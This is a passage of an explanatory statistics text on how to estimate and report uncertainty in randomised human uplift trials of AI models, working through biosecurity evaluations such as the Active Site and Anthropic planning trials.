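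Without covariates, HC2 equals Neyman's estimator, so it matches his theory better than HC3 does. HC3 makes the standard error 12% larger with five people per arm and less than 1% larger with 75. For the first attempt at Los Alamos, HC3 would give a standard error of 35 points instead of 32. When everyone in each arm has the same result, as in the example of five successes against none, all the residuals are zero, so both formulas give a standard error of zero.

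A t-based interval addresses the separate problem that a variance estimated from a few people is itself unreliable. It replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, about 2.31 for ten people and 1.98 for 150. At Los Alamos this would widen the margin of error from 62 to 73 points. Researchers can combine the t-based interval with HC2 or HC3. The t multipliers are derived for bell-shaped outcomes, so they are only a rough remedy for pass-or-fail outcomes.

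Too many covariates cause a similar problem. In an arm of five people, a regression with four covariates will normally fit every outcome perfectly, even if the covariates are random numbers, and leave no residuals from which to estimate the error. The effect shrinks as arms grow. Ten useless covariates make the basic standard error about 31% too small in an arm of 20 people and about 7% too small in an arm of 75.

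Lei and Ding (2018), in *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with a diverging number of covariates*, showed that the bell-curve interval from the interacted regression works in large trials if no participant has much more leverage than the others and the number of covariates grows more slowly than the square root of the number of participants. The square root of 150 is about 12, but the rule is about growth and doesn't make 12 covariates safe in a trial of 150 people. One or two well-chosen covariates should cause little trouble in a trial of that size, but ten might cause more. In their simulations, the variance estimates were typically too small when there were many covariates or influential participants, even though the formula leaves out the effect variance and so looks conservative.

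Lei and Ding also correct the small-sample bias. This bias appears when people with unusual covariates tend to have outcomes above or below the line, because the fitted line shifts towards their outcomes. The correction estimates this pattern by averaging the residuals, weighted by leverage, and removes its effect from the estimated uplift. The number of covariates can then grow faster, at slightly less than the two-thirds power of the number of participants.

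### Guarantees for a trial of a given size

A researcher can learn little from growth rules about the one trial they have run. Song (2026), in *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment*, derives intervals for the adjusted estimate that contain the true uplift at least 95% of the time in a trial of any size, even one with more covariates than people.

The method depends on how much the estimate would change if someone in the model arm swapped places with someone in the other arm. If no swap would change it much, the estimate must usually lie close to its average over all assignments. A second bound limits how far that average can be from the true uplift. The margin of error is the sum of these two bounds.

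But to calculate the effect of a swap, researchers would need to know how both people would have done in the other arm, which nobody can observe. The intervals therefore depend on what Song calls oracle quantities. Song also outlines limits that researchers could compute from the observed data, but presents them only as practical stand-ins. For now, the work is more useful for explaining when adjustment goes wrong than for reporting a trial's result.

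For an unadjusted pass-or-fail result, researchers don't need to know the unobserved outcomes if they assume the worst case for every swap. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality then gives a guaranteed margin of error. With arms of 77 and 76 people, that margin is 31 percentage points, about twice Neyman's margin for cell culture.

### Randomisation tests with covariates

Randomisation tests can use covariates without losing their exactness. Zhao and Ding (2020), in *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect*, compare twelve ways to measure the difference between the arms in such a test, and recommend this procedure:

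1. Fit the interacted regression and divide the estimated uplift by its robust standard error.
2. Keep each person's outcome and covariates fixed, reassign the arms at random, and repeat the calculation.
3. Do this many times. The P-value is the share of reassignments that give a ratio at least as large as the real one.

If the AI model changed nobody's result, each person's outcome would have been the same under every reassignment. The randomisation test is then exact in a trial of any size, even if the regression fits the data poorly. For the weak null, which says only that the average effect is zero, the test is valid only in large trials. If a trial randomised within morning and afternoon sessions, as Active Site's did, the reassignments should stay within sessions.

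A reshuffling test of the weak null needs to divide the difference in means by the robust standard error. Suppose that 20 of 100 people get a model that has no average effect but doubles the standard deviation of scores from 1 to 2, without changing anyone's rank. The true standard error of the difference in means is 0.45. Reshuffling mixes the scores from both arms, and because most of them come from the less variable arm, it gives a standard error of only 0.32. A test based on the difference alone would then reject the weak null in about 17% of trials instead of 5%, and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not help.

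This doesn't happen when the arms are equal in size. It also doesn't happen on a pass-or-fail task, because if the average uplift is zero, the two success rates are equal and so are the variances. In a large trial, Fisher's exact test therefore works for the weak null too, although it is exact only for the strong one.

### How large should a trial be?

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view to Romero-Severson and colleagues. For new claims about the effects of AI, they ask for a P-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% when there is no effect. They argue that false alarms are especially harmful in a young field, where early findings set precedents and researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data.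 They would accept a weaker threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

They want researchers to report the exact P-value with the effect size and its interval, and to describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", rather than treat 0.005 as another pass mark. On this view, it matters little whether the P-value for cell culture is 0.032, 0.041 or 0.059, because all three are well above 0.005.

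Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to size the trial for the stricter threshold and, without a better guide, to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For a two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, this requires about 590 people in total for an effect of 0.3 and 330 for 0.4, compared with about 350 and 200 at the usual threshold. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, requires roughly four times as many.

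Few uplift trials are that large. The median in Paskov and colleagues' study was 110 participants. Active Site planned for an effect of about 0.49 standard deviations, which is more optimistic than the guidelines recommend. Even for that effect, a threshold of 0.005 would have raised the number of participants needed from about 150 to about 260. With five people per arm, the smallest possible one-sided P-value is 0.004, which only just meets the threshold, and the smallest two-sided P-value is 0.008, which doesn't.

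A strict threshold reduces the risk of reporting uplift that isn't there, but in a small trial it also makes it easier for a developer or regulator to mistake the lack of a significant result for proof of safety. For claims that an effect is absent or small, Kelly and colleagues suggest equivalence testing, in which researchers choose the largest uplift they would consider harmless and test whether the data rule out anything bigger. With Neyman's standard error, a one-sided test at the 0.005 level would rule out an uplift of more than about 8.5 points on Active Site's core sequence.

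## What if participants are grouped, share rooms, repeat tasks or drop out?

Recruiting more people makes Neyman's interval more reliable only if the trial fits the set-up he assumed. Researchers must assign individuals by complete randomisation, record one outcome for each, and know everyone's outcome. One person's assignment must not affect another person's result. Chattopadhyay and Imbens also state that there must be only one version of "with the model" and one of "without". Uplift trials often depart from these conditions. Some departures only need a different formula, but others introduce an error into the estimate that researchers cannot detect from the data.

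### Separate draws within sessions or sites

When researchers randomise separately within strata, such as morning and afternoon sessions, they average the uplifts of the strata, weighted by the number of people. The matching variance estimate is

V̂ = Σ (Nₖ/N)² × [s₁ₖ²/N₁ₖ + s₀ₖ²/N₀ₖ]

where stratum k has Nₖ of the N participants, N₁ₖ of them with the model and N₀ₖ without, and s₁ₖ² and s₀ₖ² are the sample variances of their outcomes.

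For example, a morning session has 80 people and an afternoon session has 40, with half of each in the model arm. In the morning, 70% succeed with the model and 50% without. In the afternoon, when the participants are less skilled, the rates are 30% and 10%. The uplift is 20 points in both sessions. The variance estimate is 0.0118 for the morning and 0.0158 for the afternoon, and the weighted sum is 4/9 × 0.0118 + 1/9 × 0.0158 = 0.0070, which gives a standard error of 8.4 points. Pooling everyone gives a larger standard error of 9.0 points, because it counts the skill gap between sessions as a source of error even though randomising within sessions had already balanced that gap across the arms.

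The weighted estimate matters even more when the share of people in the model arm differs between sessions. If most morning participants had the model and most afternoon participants did not, the morning group's greater skill would inflate the model's estimated benefit in a raw comparison of the arms.

The stratified formula is still conservative, but it overestimates the variance on average only when effects differ within a stratum. If the strata are morning and afternoon, and a model saves every morning participant two hours and every afternoon participant five, the formula is right on average.

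### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair trial, each pair is a stratum with one person in each arm. The stratified formula then fails, because the sample variance for each arm divides by the number of people in that arm minus one, which is zero.

The usual replacement is the sample variance of the within-pair differences in outcomes, divided by the number of pairs. It is also conservative, but for a different reason from the stratified formula. It overstates the variance whenever the average effect differs from pair to pair.

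Suppose the model raises each beginner's score by 10 points and each experienced person's by 2, and a trial has two pairs of each. If all the beginners are equally skilled, and so are all the experienced people, the differences within pairs are 10, 10, 2 and 2 whoever gets the model. The estimated uplift is always 6, so its true variance is zero. But the differences have a sample variance of 21.3, so the usual formula gives a variance of 21.3/4 = 5.3, or a standard error of 2.3 points. If the beginners formed one group of four and the experienced people another, the stratified formula would correctly give zero.

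Statisticians have therefore often advised having at least two people per arm in every stratum, even though finer matching tends to make the uplift estimate more precise. Fogarty (2017), in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*, offers a way to keep the pairs. The estimated uplift is still the average of the pair differences. To estimate its variance, researchers fit a regression that predicts each pair's difference from the pair's covariates, and use only the variation that the regression doesn't explain. In the example, the standard error is zero because experience predicts the differences perfectly, leaving no unexplained variation.

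This works because a pair's difference is the average effect in that pair plus an error that depends on which of the two got the model. The usual formula counts variation from both sources. The regression removes the part of the variation in effects that covariates can predict. It would also absorb some of the chance error, so Fogarty first divides each difference by the square root of 1 minus its leverage, which corrects for this on average. The resulting variance estimate is never too small on average, even if the true relationship is not linear, and in large trials it is no larger than the usual estimate under mild conditions. The regression helps more when the covariates better predict who benefits from the model. A covariate that predicts only who succeeds would improve the matching but not the variance estimate.

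The method also covers other designs where each stratum has only one person in one of the arms, such as groups of three with one model user.

### Teams

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which people played the part of attackers (a "red-team" study). Small teams wrote plans, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone, and experts scored each team's plan. The scores with and without models did not differ significantly. The models are long out of date, but the design still shows why an analysis should count teams rather than people when each team produces a single scored plan.

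A team that writes one plan has one outcome, however many people worked on it. Its two potential outcomes are the scores its plan would get with and without the model. Neyman's formula then applies with teams in place of people, so N₁ and N₀ are numbers of teams.

Suppose an invented trial has 36 people in 12 teams of three, with six teams per arm, and the teams' plan scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each arm. The standard error is √(2.25/6 + 2.25/6) = 0.87 points. If an analyst gives every member their team's score and enters 36 people into the formula, the standard error falls to 0.47, even though the extra rows are copies and add no information. With 12 teams, the t-based multiplier is about 2.23, so the correct margin of error is about 1.9 points instead of the 0.9 that the analyst would report.

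When each team member has their own result, the simplest correct analysis averages the results within each team and treats each team as one observation. Compared with assigning people individually, assigning whole teams of m people multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. With three members and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so 36 people in teams give about the same precision as 18 assigned individually. If the correlation is zero, assigning by team does not increase the variance.

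A team study that finds no significant difference can therefore still be consistent with a large uplift. Adding a fourth member to each team would do little to rule that out, but splitting the same people into more teams would help, if the task allows it.

### Many answers from each person

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had two cohorts with different designs. One cohort had 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, who worked on long coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a task and a condition, and most completed one task. The other cohort had ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English or psychology, who worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The six question sets contained 206 questions.

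The ten participants alternated between having models and having only the internet on successive tasks, instead of being assigned at random. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability. But Neyman's variance describes how an estimate would change under other random assignments, and a fixed rule doesn't produce random assignments. People could also carry over what they learned from a model to their next question without one, which would make the models look less useful than they were.

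Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The published figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long design task in which everyone received the key research paper at the start, which may have provided much of the help that a model would otherwise give.

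Answers from the same person tend to be similar, because some people are better at the questions than others. Zhang and colleagues analysed measures taken from participants' written comments, such as comment length, using mixed models, which are regressions that give each participant and each question its own starting level. For accuracy, they say only that the estimate adjusts for variability.

An invented trial with similar success rates shows how much this can matter. Twenty people each answer 40 questions, ten of them always with a model and ten always without. Accuracy is 17% with the model and 5% without. Treating the 400 answers in each arm as independent gives

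√(0.17 × 0.83/399 + 0.05 × 0.95/399) = 2.2 points

But the researchers assigned people, so each person's accuracy should count as one outcome. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points in the model arm and 5 in the other, the standard error is

√(0.10²/10 + 0.05²/10) = 3.5 points

The interval around the 12-point uplift widens from about 8–16 to 5–19 because the 400 answers in each arm carry only as much information as about 150 independent ones. Adding more questions would improve precision less and less, since it makes each person's score more exact but doesn't reduce the differences between people. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error would fall only to about 2.8 points.

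The wider interval still excludes zero, so repeated answers alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. But a gap of 5 or 6 points that looked clear could easily become uncertain once the analysis allowed for repeated answers.

The unit depends on what researchers randomise. If they randomly chose which of each participant's questions came with the model, each participant would be a stratum and each question a unit. The stratified formula would then give the uncertainty about these people's average uplift on these questions, if nothing carried over from one question to the next. Interim results never count as extra units. Participants in this trial submitted a best guess every 30 minutes, so one attempt at a question could produce several records.

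Hong and colleagues faced the same issue when they pooled the five tasks of the Active Site trial. They compared statistical models with and without a term for each participant's skill. The models with the term predicted held-out results much better, so a participant's success on one task evidently helped predict their success on the others.

### One room per arm

The two arms of the Active Site trial worked in separate spaces. If a faulty incubator in the internet arm's room had lowered everyone's chance of success there by 10 percentage points, the estimated uplift would have risen by 10 points for a reason unrelated to the models. Neyman's estimator would have shown nothing unusual, because it measures how much people within an arm differ from each other, and the fault would have affected all of them.

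There is no record of such a fault, but rooms can also differ in small ways, such as better light, a more helpful supervisor or a discouraging mood. If these differences typically shifted each room's cell culture success rate by 5 points up or down, they would add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the variance. Neyman's estimate for that task was 0.0061, so the true standard error would be about 10.5 points instead of 7.8. Doubling the number of participants would reduce Neyman's standard error to 5.5 points but the true one only to about 9.0. The 5-point figure is a guess, and we can't get a better one from a trial with one room per arm, because neither arm has a second room to compare with the first.

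Covariates cannot help either. A skills test taken before the trial cannot adjust for an incubator that breaks in week three. Adding the room to the regression does not help, because everyone with the model is in one room and everyone without it is in the other, so the regression cannot separate the room's effect from the model's.

Organisers have to address this in the trial's design. If they run a morning and an afternoon session, they could swap the rooms between them, so that each room is used for the model arm once. If the sessions are equal in size, any lasting difference between the rooms raises the estimate in one session and lowers it by the same amount in the other. A fault that occurs in only one session would still affect the estimate. Using several rooms per arm and counting rooms as teams would account for such faults too, but would make the effective sample much smaller.

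### Leaks between the arms

Organisers separate the arms to stop a model's help from reaching the control arm. In 16 interviews, Paskov and colleagues heard about two ways this can happen. In a spillover, the help comes through other participants, for example when someone in the model arm shares a useful tip over lunch. In contamination, people in the control arm use a model themselves. One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group can rarely obtain the drug.

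Contamination changes what the trial measures, but Neyman's argument still holds. If Ben would secretly use a chatbot whenever he is in the control arm, his outcome there is still a fixed number, and the difference in means still estimates the average effect of being assigned to the model arm. However, it understates the effect of using a model. To estimate that effect, researchers divide the effect of assignment by the difference between the two arms' shares of users, instead of by the model arm's share alone. This also assumes that nobody would use a model only if assigned to the control arm. In the Active Site trial, 65 of the 76 people in the internet arm said that they had never used AI tools, two had used them once, two occasionally, and seven gave no answer. For cell culture, counting the four as users gives 13.6/(0.974 − 0.053) = 14.7 points. Counting the seven as well gives 16.4.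 Both figures probably overcorrect, because they treat occasional use as equal to weeks of access. The division also widens the interval by the same factor, so an interval that included zero still does.

Spillovers are a more serious problem because Maya's result depends on who else has the model. In principle, she has a different outcome for each of the 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible model arms, instead of two outcomes. Tips that reach the control arm shrink the estimated uplift. Tips that spread within the model arm make its members succeed or fail together, and Neyman's estimator doesn't account for this for the same reason that it doesn't account for a broken incubator. Where people are bound to talk, as in a classroom, researchers can assign whole classes to each arm and count each class as one unit.

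Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, staggered schedules, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to breaking the rules. They also warned that a bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-task participants by the hour, without a success bonus, and logged all use of models on their platform, though they could not rule out use elsewhere.

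Removing control participants who used AI against the rules can bias the comparison between arms. They may be the ones who were struggling, and nobody can identify the people in the model arm who would have cheated if assigned to the control arm. Hong and colleagues' main analysis included the four participants who admitted using AI. Repeating the analysis without those four did not change the conclusions.

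### Models that change during the trial

Unlike a drug, a language model can change during a trial, because its developer can update it without telling anyone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed during preparations that a model had started refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

Neyman's formula still works if everyone in the model arm gets a new version of the model on the same day. Each participant has one outcome with the model, which is the result of using the old version first and the new one afterwards. But the estimated uplift is for that sequence, not for either version alone. In the Active Site trial, GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the estimate provides little evidence of what either could do over a full eight weeks.

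Participants may get different versions of the model at the same time, for example when a developer rolls out an update gradually. Maya then has no single result "with the model", because her result depends on which version she receives. Researchers can still compare the arms, but the average they estimate depends on a mix of versions that they did not choose and often did not record.

Trials that admit people in waves can limit the problem by randomising within each wave and treating waves as strata. This keeps the effect of a newer model from being confused with a difference in recruits' ability. It also gives a separate, though less precise, estimate for each wave. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed would prefer a guarantee, which only developers can give, that the model version will stay fixed for the length of a study.

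### Shared graders

A strict grader who marks only the control arm has the same effect as a bad room. If one arm's graders would pass the same work 5 percentage points more often than the other's, the estimate is off by 5 points and the standard error doesn't change. When every grader marks a random mixture from both arms, strictness affects the arms equally on average, and the remaining chance differences add to the variation within each arm, which Neyman's estimator can capture.

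Mixing works best when graders cannot tell which arm a piece of work came from. Paskov and colleagues mention blinding graders as a partial remedy for the effects of expectations. The Active Site assessors judged physical samples and instrument readings, which contain few clues about the arm. Written work is harder to disguise. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with models wrote comments that were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader could often guess the origin of such text even with the name removed.

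### People who leave

Of the 25 people who left the Active Site trial early or missed too many sessions, 13 were in the model arm and 12 in the internet arm. Hong and colleagues also analyse only the 128 participants who met the attendance rule, 64 in each arm. The one-sided P-value for cell culture is 0.059 in the main analysis and 0.025 in this one, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The standard error barely changes, from 7.8 to 7.9 points. The P-value falls because the estimated uplift rises from 13.6 to 17.2 points. Only four of the 25 had succeeded at cell culture, two in each arm, so leaving out all 25 removes mostly failures and widens the gap between the arms' success rates.

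The smaller P-value can be trusted if the same 25 people would have left whichever arm they were in. The other 128 are then a smaller finite population that was randomly divided between the arms, and Neyman's argument holds for them. The argument fails if the model affects who stays.

In a hypothetical trial of 200 people, half of each arm would succeed and half would fail, with or without the model. The model does keep people motivated, so everyone in the model arm finishes, while 20 of the 50 people in the internet arm who would have failed drop out. Among those who finish, 50 of 100 succeed with the model and 50 of 80 without it, so the model appears to lower the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. A trial ten times as large would have the same bias and a much narrower confidence interval.

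Similar numbers of dropouts in the two arms, such as 13 and 12, are reassuring, but different sorts of people may still have left each arm. A committee that didn't know the assignments decided who met the attendance rule, which prevents favouritism but doesn't correct for any effect of the models on attendance. The same problem affects any comparison limited to participants who reached a certain stage, such as the number of attempts that successful participants needed.

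### Counting leavers as failures

The main analysis counts people who left without succeeding as failures. If the question is whether someone given access to a model completes the task within eight weeks, every outcome is known, because a person who left in week two did not complete it. Neyman's formula then applies to all 153 people. If the models made some participants more likely to persevere, that is part of the effect of access.

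The concern about a determined attacker may be closer to the question of what people would have achieved had they stayed. For that question, counting leavers as failures assumes that none of them would have succeeded. Giving leavers a score of zero is even more arbitrary, since someone who left before a test would be unlikely to have scored exactly zero on it.

Researchers can instead calculate how much the missing results could change the estimate. To get the lowest possible estimate, they assume that every leaver with an unknown result would have failed if assigned to the model arm and succeeded if assigned to the internet arm. To get the highest, they assume the reverse. For cell culture, 11 leavers in the model arm and 10 in the internet arm had not succeeded. The table uses Neyman's formula for each interval.

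| Treatment of the leavers | With models | Internet only | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.9 |
| Leave out | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 points | 1.6 to 32.7 |
| Least favourable to the models | 53 of 77 | 52 of 76 | 0.4 points | −14.4 to 15.2 |
| Most favourable to the models | 64 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 27.9 points | 13.8 to 41.9 |

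The two extreme estimates differ by 27 points, which is the share of unknown results in one arm plus the share in the other. A larger trial with the same dropout rates would have the same gap. An interval that also allows for chance runs from the lower end of the least favourable interval to the upper end of the most favourable one, −14.4 to 41.9. Each extreme fills in the missing results by a fixed rule for each arm, so Neyman's argument applies to both.

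That range is too wide to be of much use, but a mild assumption narrows it. If the people who left would have done no better than those who stayed in their arm, the estimate must lie between about 5 and 25 points. Researchers can also give extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left, an approach that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees mention. This works only if the researchers measured whatever made people leave.

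For the core sequence, all nine successes came from people who met the attendance rule. If all 13 leavers in the model arm would have succeeded, and none of the leavers in the internet arm, the estimated uplift would be 15.5 points instead of −1.4, well above the upper end of the published interval. That scenario is very unlikely, because only four of the 64 people who stayed in the model arm succeeded. But a developer that wants to rule out a large uplift among people who never give up has to rely on that judgment about the leavers as well as on the interval.

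## Does the method work when uplift is reported as a ratio?

AI developers often report uplift as a ratio. If 20% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 50% complete it when they also have a model, the ratio is 2.5, or "2.5× uplift". Ratios are appealing when the task stands in for a more dangerous one. Success rates in the trial may differ greatly from those of real attackers, but a developer may hope that the model would multiply both by a similar factor.

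The same ratio can correspond to very different percentage-point differences. A model that doubles a success rate from 1% to 2% adds 10 successes per 1,000 people, while one that doubles it from 40% to 80% adds 400. Hong and colleagues published both measures for each task in the Active Site trial, and the two can rank tasks in opposite orders. Cell culture has a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 13.6 percentage points. A task on measuring RNA has a higher ratio, 1.58, but a difference of only 3.8 points, because few people succeeded in either arm (8 of 77 against 5 of 76).

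The control arm's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. Because 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone in the model arm had succeeded. If 90% of people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot that found no evidence of uplift, but in which even the people without a model did surprisingly well.

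### Anthropic's planning trials

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

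Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4 (2.53× uplift) and 42% ± 11% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70× uplift). An older model, Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53× when Deloitte applied its updated rubric. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need the stricter safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for them.

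The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the AI-assisted group would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. Anthropic expected significant additional risk at a ratio of 5 or a difference of 80 points, and the trial could not have reached either level.

A ratio of scores also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the rubric gave everyone 10 points for steps that anybody could do. Removing those points would turn scores of 63 and 25 into 53 and 15, raising the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5, but the difference would still be 38 points. Success rates don't have this problem, because zero always means nobody succeeded.

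Anthropic has since run other kinds of uplift trial. It lists two in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and two in its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *Section 2*, an independent online summary of the Mythos Preview card, participants with that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in one of the trials, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure uplift over working unaided. If the groups took part in separate trials, participants weren't randomly assigned to models, so Neyman's argument doesn't apply to the comparison.

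Some newer cards contain no uplift trial. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists only automated biological tests. It says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the effect of a more capable model in words, as "significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

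### From a difference to a ratio

Neyman's exact results for the difference in means and its variance hold only approximately for a ratio. In the trial with Maya, Ben, Carla and David, the true success rates are 75% with the model and 25% without it, so the true ratio is 3. Three of the six assignments give ratios of 1, 1 and 2. In the other three, nobody in the control arm succeeds, so the ratio requires dividing by zero. No assignment gives 3, and the six results have no average. Ding and Dasgupta point out that if an arm can end up with no successes, the estimated log ratio has no finite mean or variance, whatever the size of the trial.

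That outcome becomes very rare in a large trial, but estimated ratios still tend to be too high. Suppose the true rates are 10% with the model and 5% without it, so the true ratio is 2. If chance made the observed control rate 2.5% half the time and 7.5% the other half, the estimated ratio would be 4 or 1.3, which averages 2.7.

Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. Its variance follows from the variances of the two arms:

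1. The log ratio is ln p̂₁ − ln p̂₀, where p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed success rates with and without the model.
2. A small error in a rate changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the rate. For example, overestimating a rate of 50% by 1 point raises its logarithm by about 0.01/0.50 = 0.02.
3. The error in the log ratio is therefore about (p̂₁ − p₁)/p₁ − (p̂₀ − p₀)/p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the true rates for all participants.
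4. Dividing a quantity by a constant divides its variance by the square of that constant. If V̂₁ and V̂₀ are the two arms' terms in Neyman's estimator, the estimated variance is

V̂(log ratio) = V̂₁/p̂₁² + V̂₀/p̂₀²

Researchers calculate the interval for the log ratio in the usual way and then convert its endpoints back into ratios. The same formula works for scores, with each arm's mean in place of its success rate. The approximation in the second step is accurate only when each rate's standard error is small compared with the rate.

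### The Active Site results as ratios

For cell culture, the variance terms from the two arms are 0.00282 and 0.00330, and the success rates are 0.688 and 0.553. The variance of the log ratio is

0.00282/0.688² + 0.00330/0.553² = 0.0168

so the standard error is 0.129. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.220, and its 95% interval runs from −0.034 to 0.473. Converted back, the ratio is 1.25 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.61. Hong and colleagues published 0.97 to 1.62.

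For the core sequence, with 4 successes among 77 people against 5 among 76, the same steps give a variance of 0.240 + 0.189 = 0.429. The ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.22 to 2.85. Hong and colleagues published a narrower interval, 0.24 to 2.62, using Koopman's method, which tests each possible ratio using the pair of success rates that has that ratio and best fits the data. The two methods differ more here because the approximation is worse. The standard error of the internet arm's success rate is 44% of the rate itself for the core sequence, compared with 10% for cell culture.

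An approach named after the statistician Edgar Fieller also gives an interval for a ratio, using Neyman's exact results. To test whether the true ratio is 2, for example, researchers multiply every control outcome by 2 and compare the arms' means. If the ratio is 2, this difference averages exactly zero over all assignments, and Neyman's variance estimator is conservative for it. The interval contains every ratio that the test doesn't reject. It still relies on a bell curve, but not on the logarithm. For cell culture it runs from 0.97 to 1.63, close to the other two intervals. For the core sequence it runs from 0.03 to 5.8, so the limits of 0.22 and 2.85 depend heavily on the choice of method.

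Multiplying the observed control rate by the upper limit of a ratio can also overstate the plausible gain. For the core sequence, 2.62 times 6.6% is about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, but the published interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points. The multiplication treats the control rate as exactly 6.6%, when that rate is uncertain too and a high ratio is most plausible if the true rate is lower.

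Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which for cell culture is 53/24 in the model arm and 42/34 in the internet arm. The odds ratio is 1.79, although the success rate rose only 1.25-fold. Assuming a constant effect, Ding and Dasgupta give the variance of the log odds ratio as the sum of one divided by each of the four counts, which makes the interval for the odds ratio 0.92 to 3.46. One advantage of odds ratios is that counting failures instead of successes only turns 1.79 into 1/1.79. With ordinary ratios, the same result can appear as 25% more successes or 30% fewer failures.

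### The finite-population correction

The variance formula for the log ratio is also conservative in a large trial. The log ratio behaves like a difference in means between the rescaled outcomes Yᵢ(1)/p₁ and Yᵢ(0)/p₀, because each arm's error is divided by that arm's success rate. Neyman's formula for the variance of that difference subtracts a third term, the variance of the rescaled effects divided by N, which researchers usually leave out. Leaving it out overstates the variance unless the model multiplies everyone's outcome by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount.

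As with the sharp bound for a difference, the omitted term is smallest on a pass-or-fail task when the model harms nobody or helps nobody. Suppose it harms nobody and the uplift is τ. The participants then have the following rescaled effects:

| Participants | Share | Rescaled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | p₀ | 1/p₁ − 1/p₀ |
| Succeed only with the model | τ | 1/p₁ |
| Fail either way | 1 − p₁ | 0 |

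These effects average zero, and the average of their squares simplifies to τ/(p₁p₀). By the same argument when the model helps nobody, the amount to subtract from the variance of the log ratio is

|τ̂| / [(N − 1) p̂₁p̂₀]

For cell culture this is 0.136/(152 × 0.688 × 0.553) = 0.0023. The variance falls by 14%, from 0.0168 to 0.0144, and the interval narrows from 0.97–1.61 to 0.98–1.58. The interval still includes 1, the ratio that corresponds to no uplift.

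Ding and Dasgupta reach the same correction in a different way. They assume that the model adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, which gives a variance of 0.0162 for cell culture. They then subtract 0.0020, based on their bound for the effect variance, which leaves 0.0142. This differs slightly from 0.0144 because they divide by the size of each arm instead of the size minus one. They also derive a correction for the bias of the log ratio, but it only changes the cell culture ratio from 1.246 to 1.244.

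### How precise are Anthropic's ratios?

Anthropic's account of the planning trial doesn't define the ± figures or explain how participants were divided between the groups. If the assignment was random, the log-ratio formula gives very different intervals depending on what ± means. Where the interval depends on group size, the table assumes nine people per group.

| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 ratio (2.53) | Sonnet 4 ratio (1.70) | Opus 4 difference (38 points) |
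|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 26 to 50 |
| 95% margin of error of the mean | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 20 to 56 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 | 2 to 74 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 in every row, which supports the decision not to rule out the risk. The interval for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8 only if the ± figure is a standard deviation. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they use the multiplier of 1.96 for very small groups.

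If ± is a standard error, the interval for the Opus 4 ratio includes 1, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. The intervals conflict because the control average is then uncertain by about half its value, which is too much for the log approximation to be accurate.

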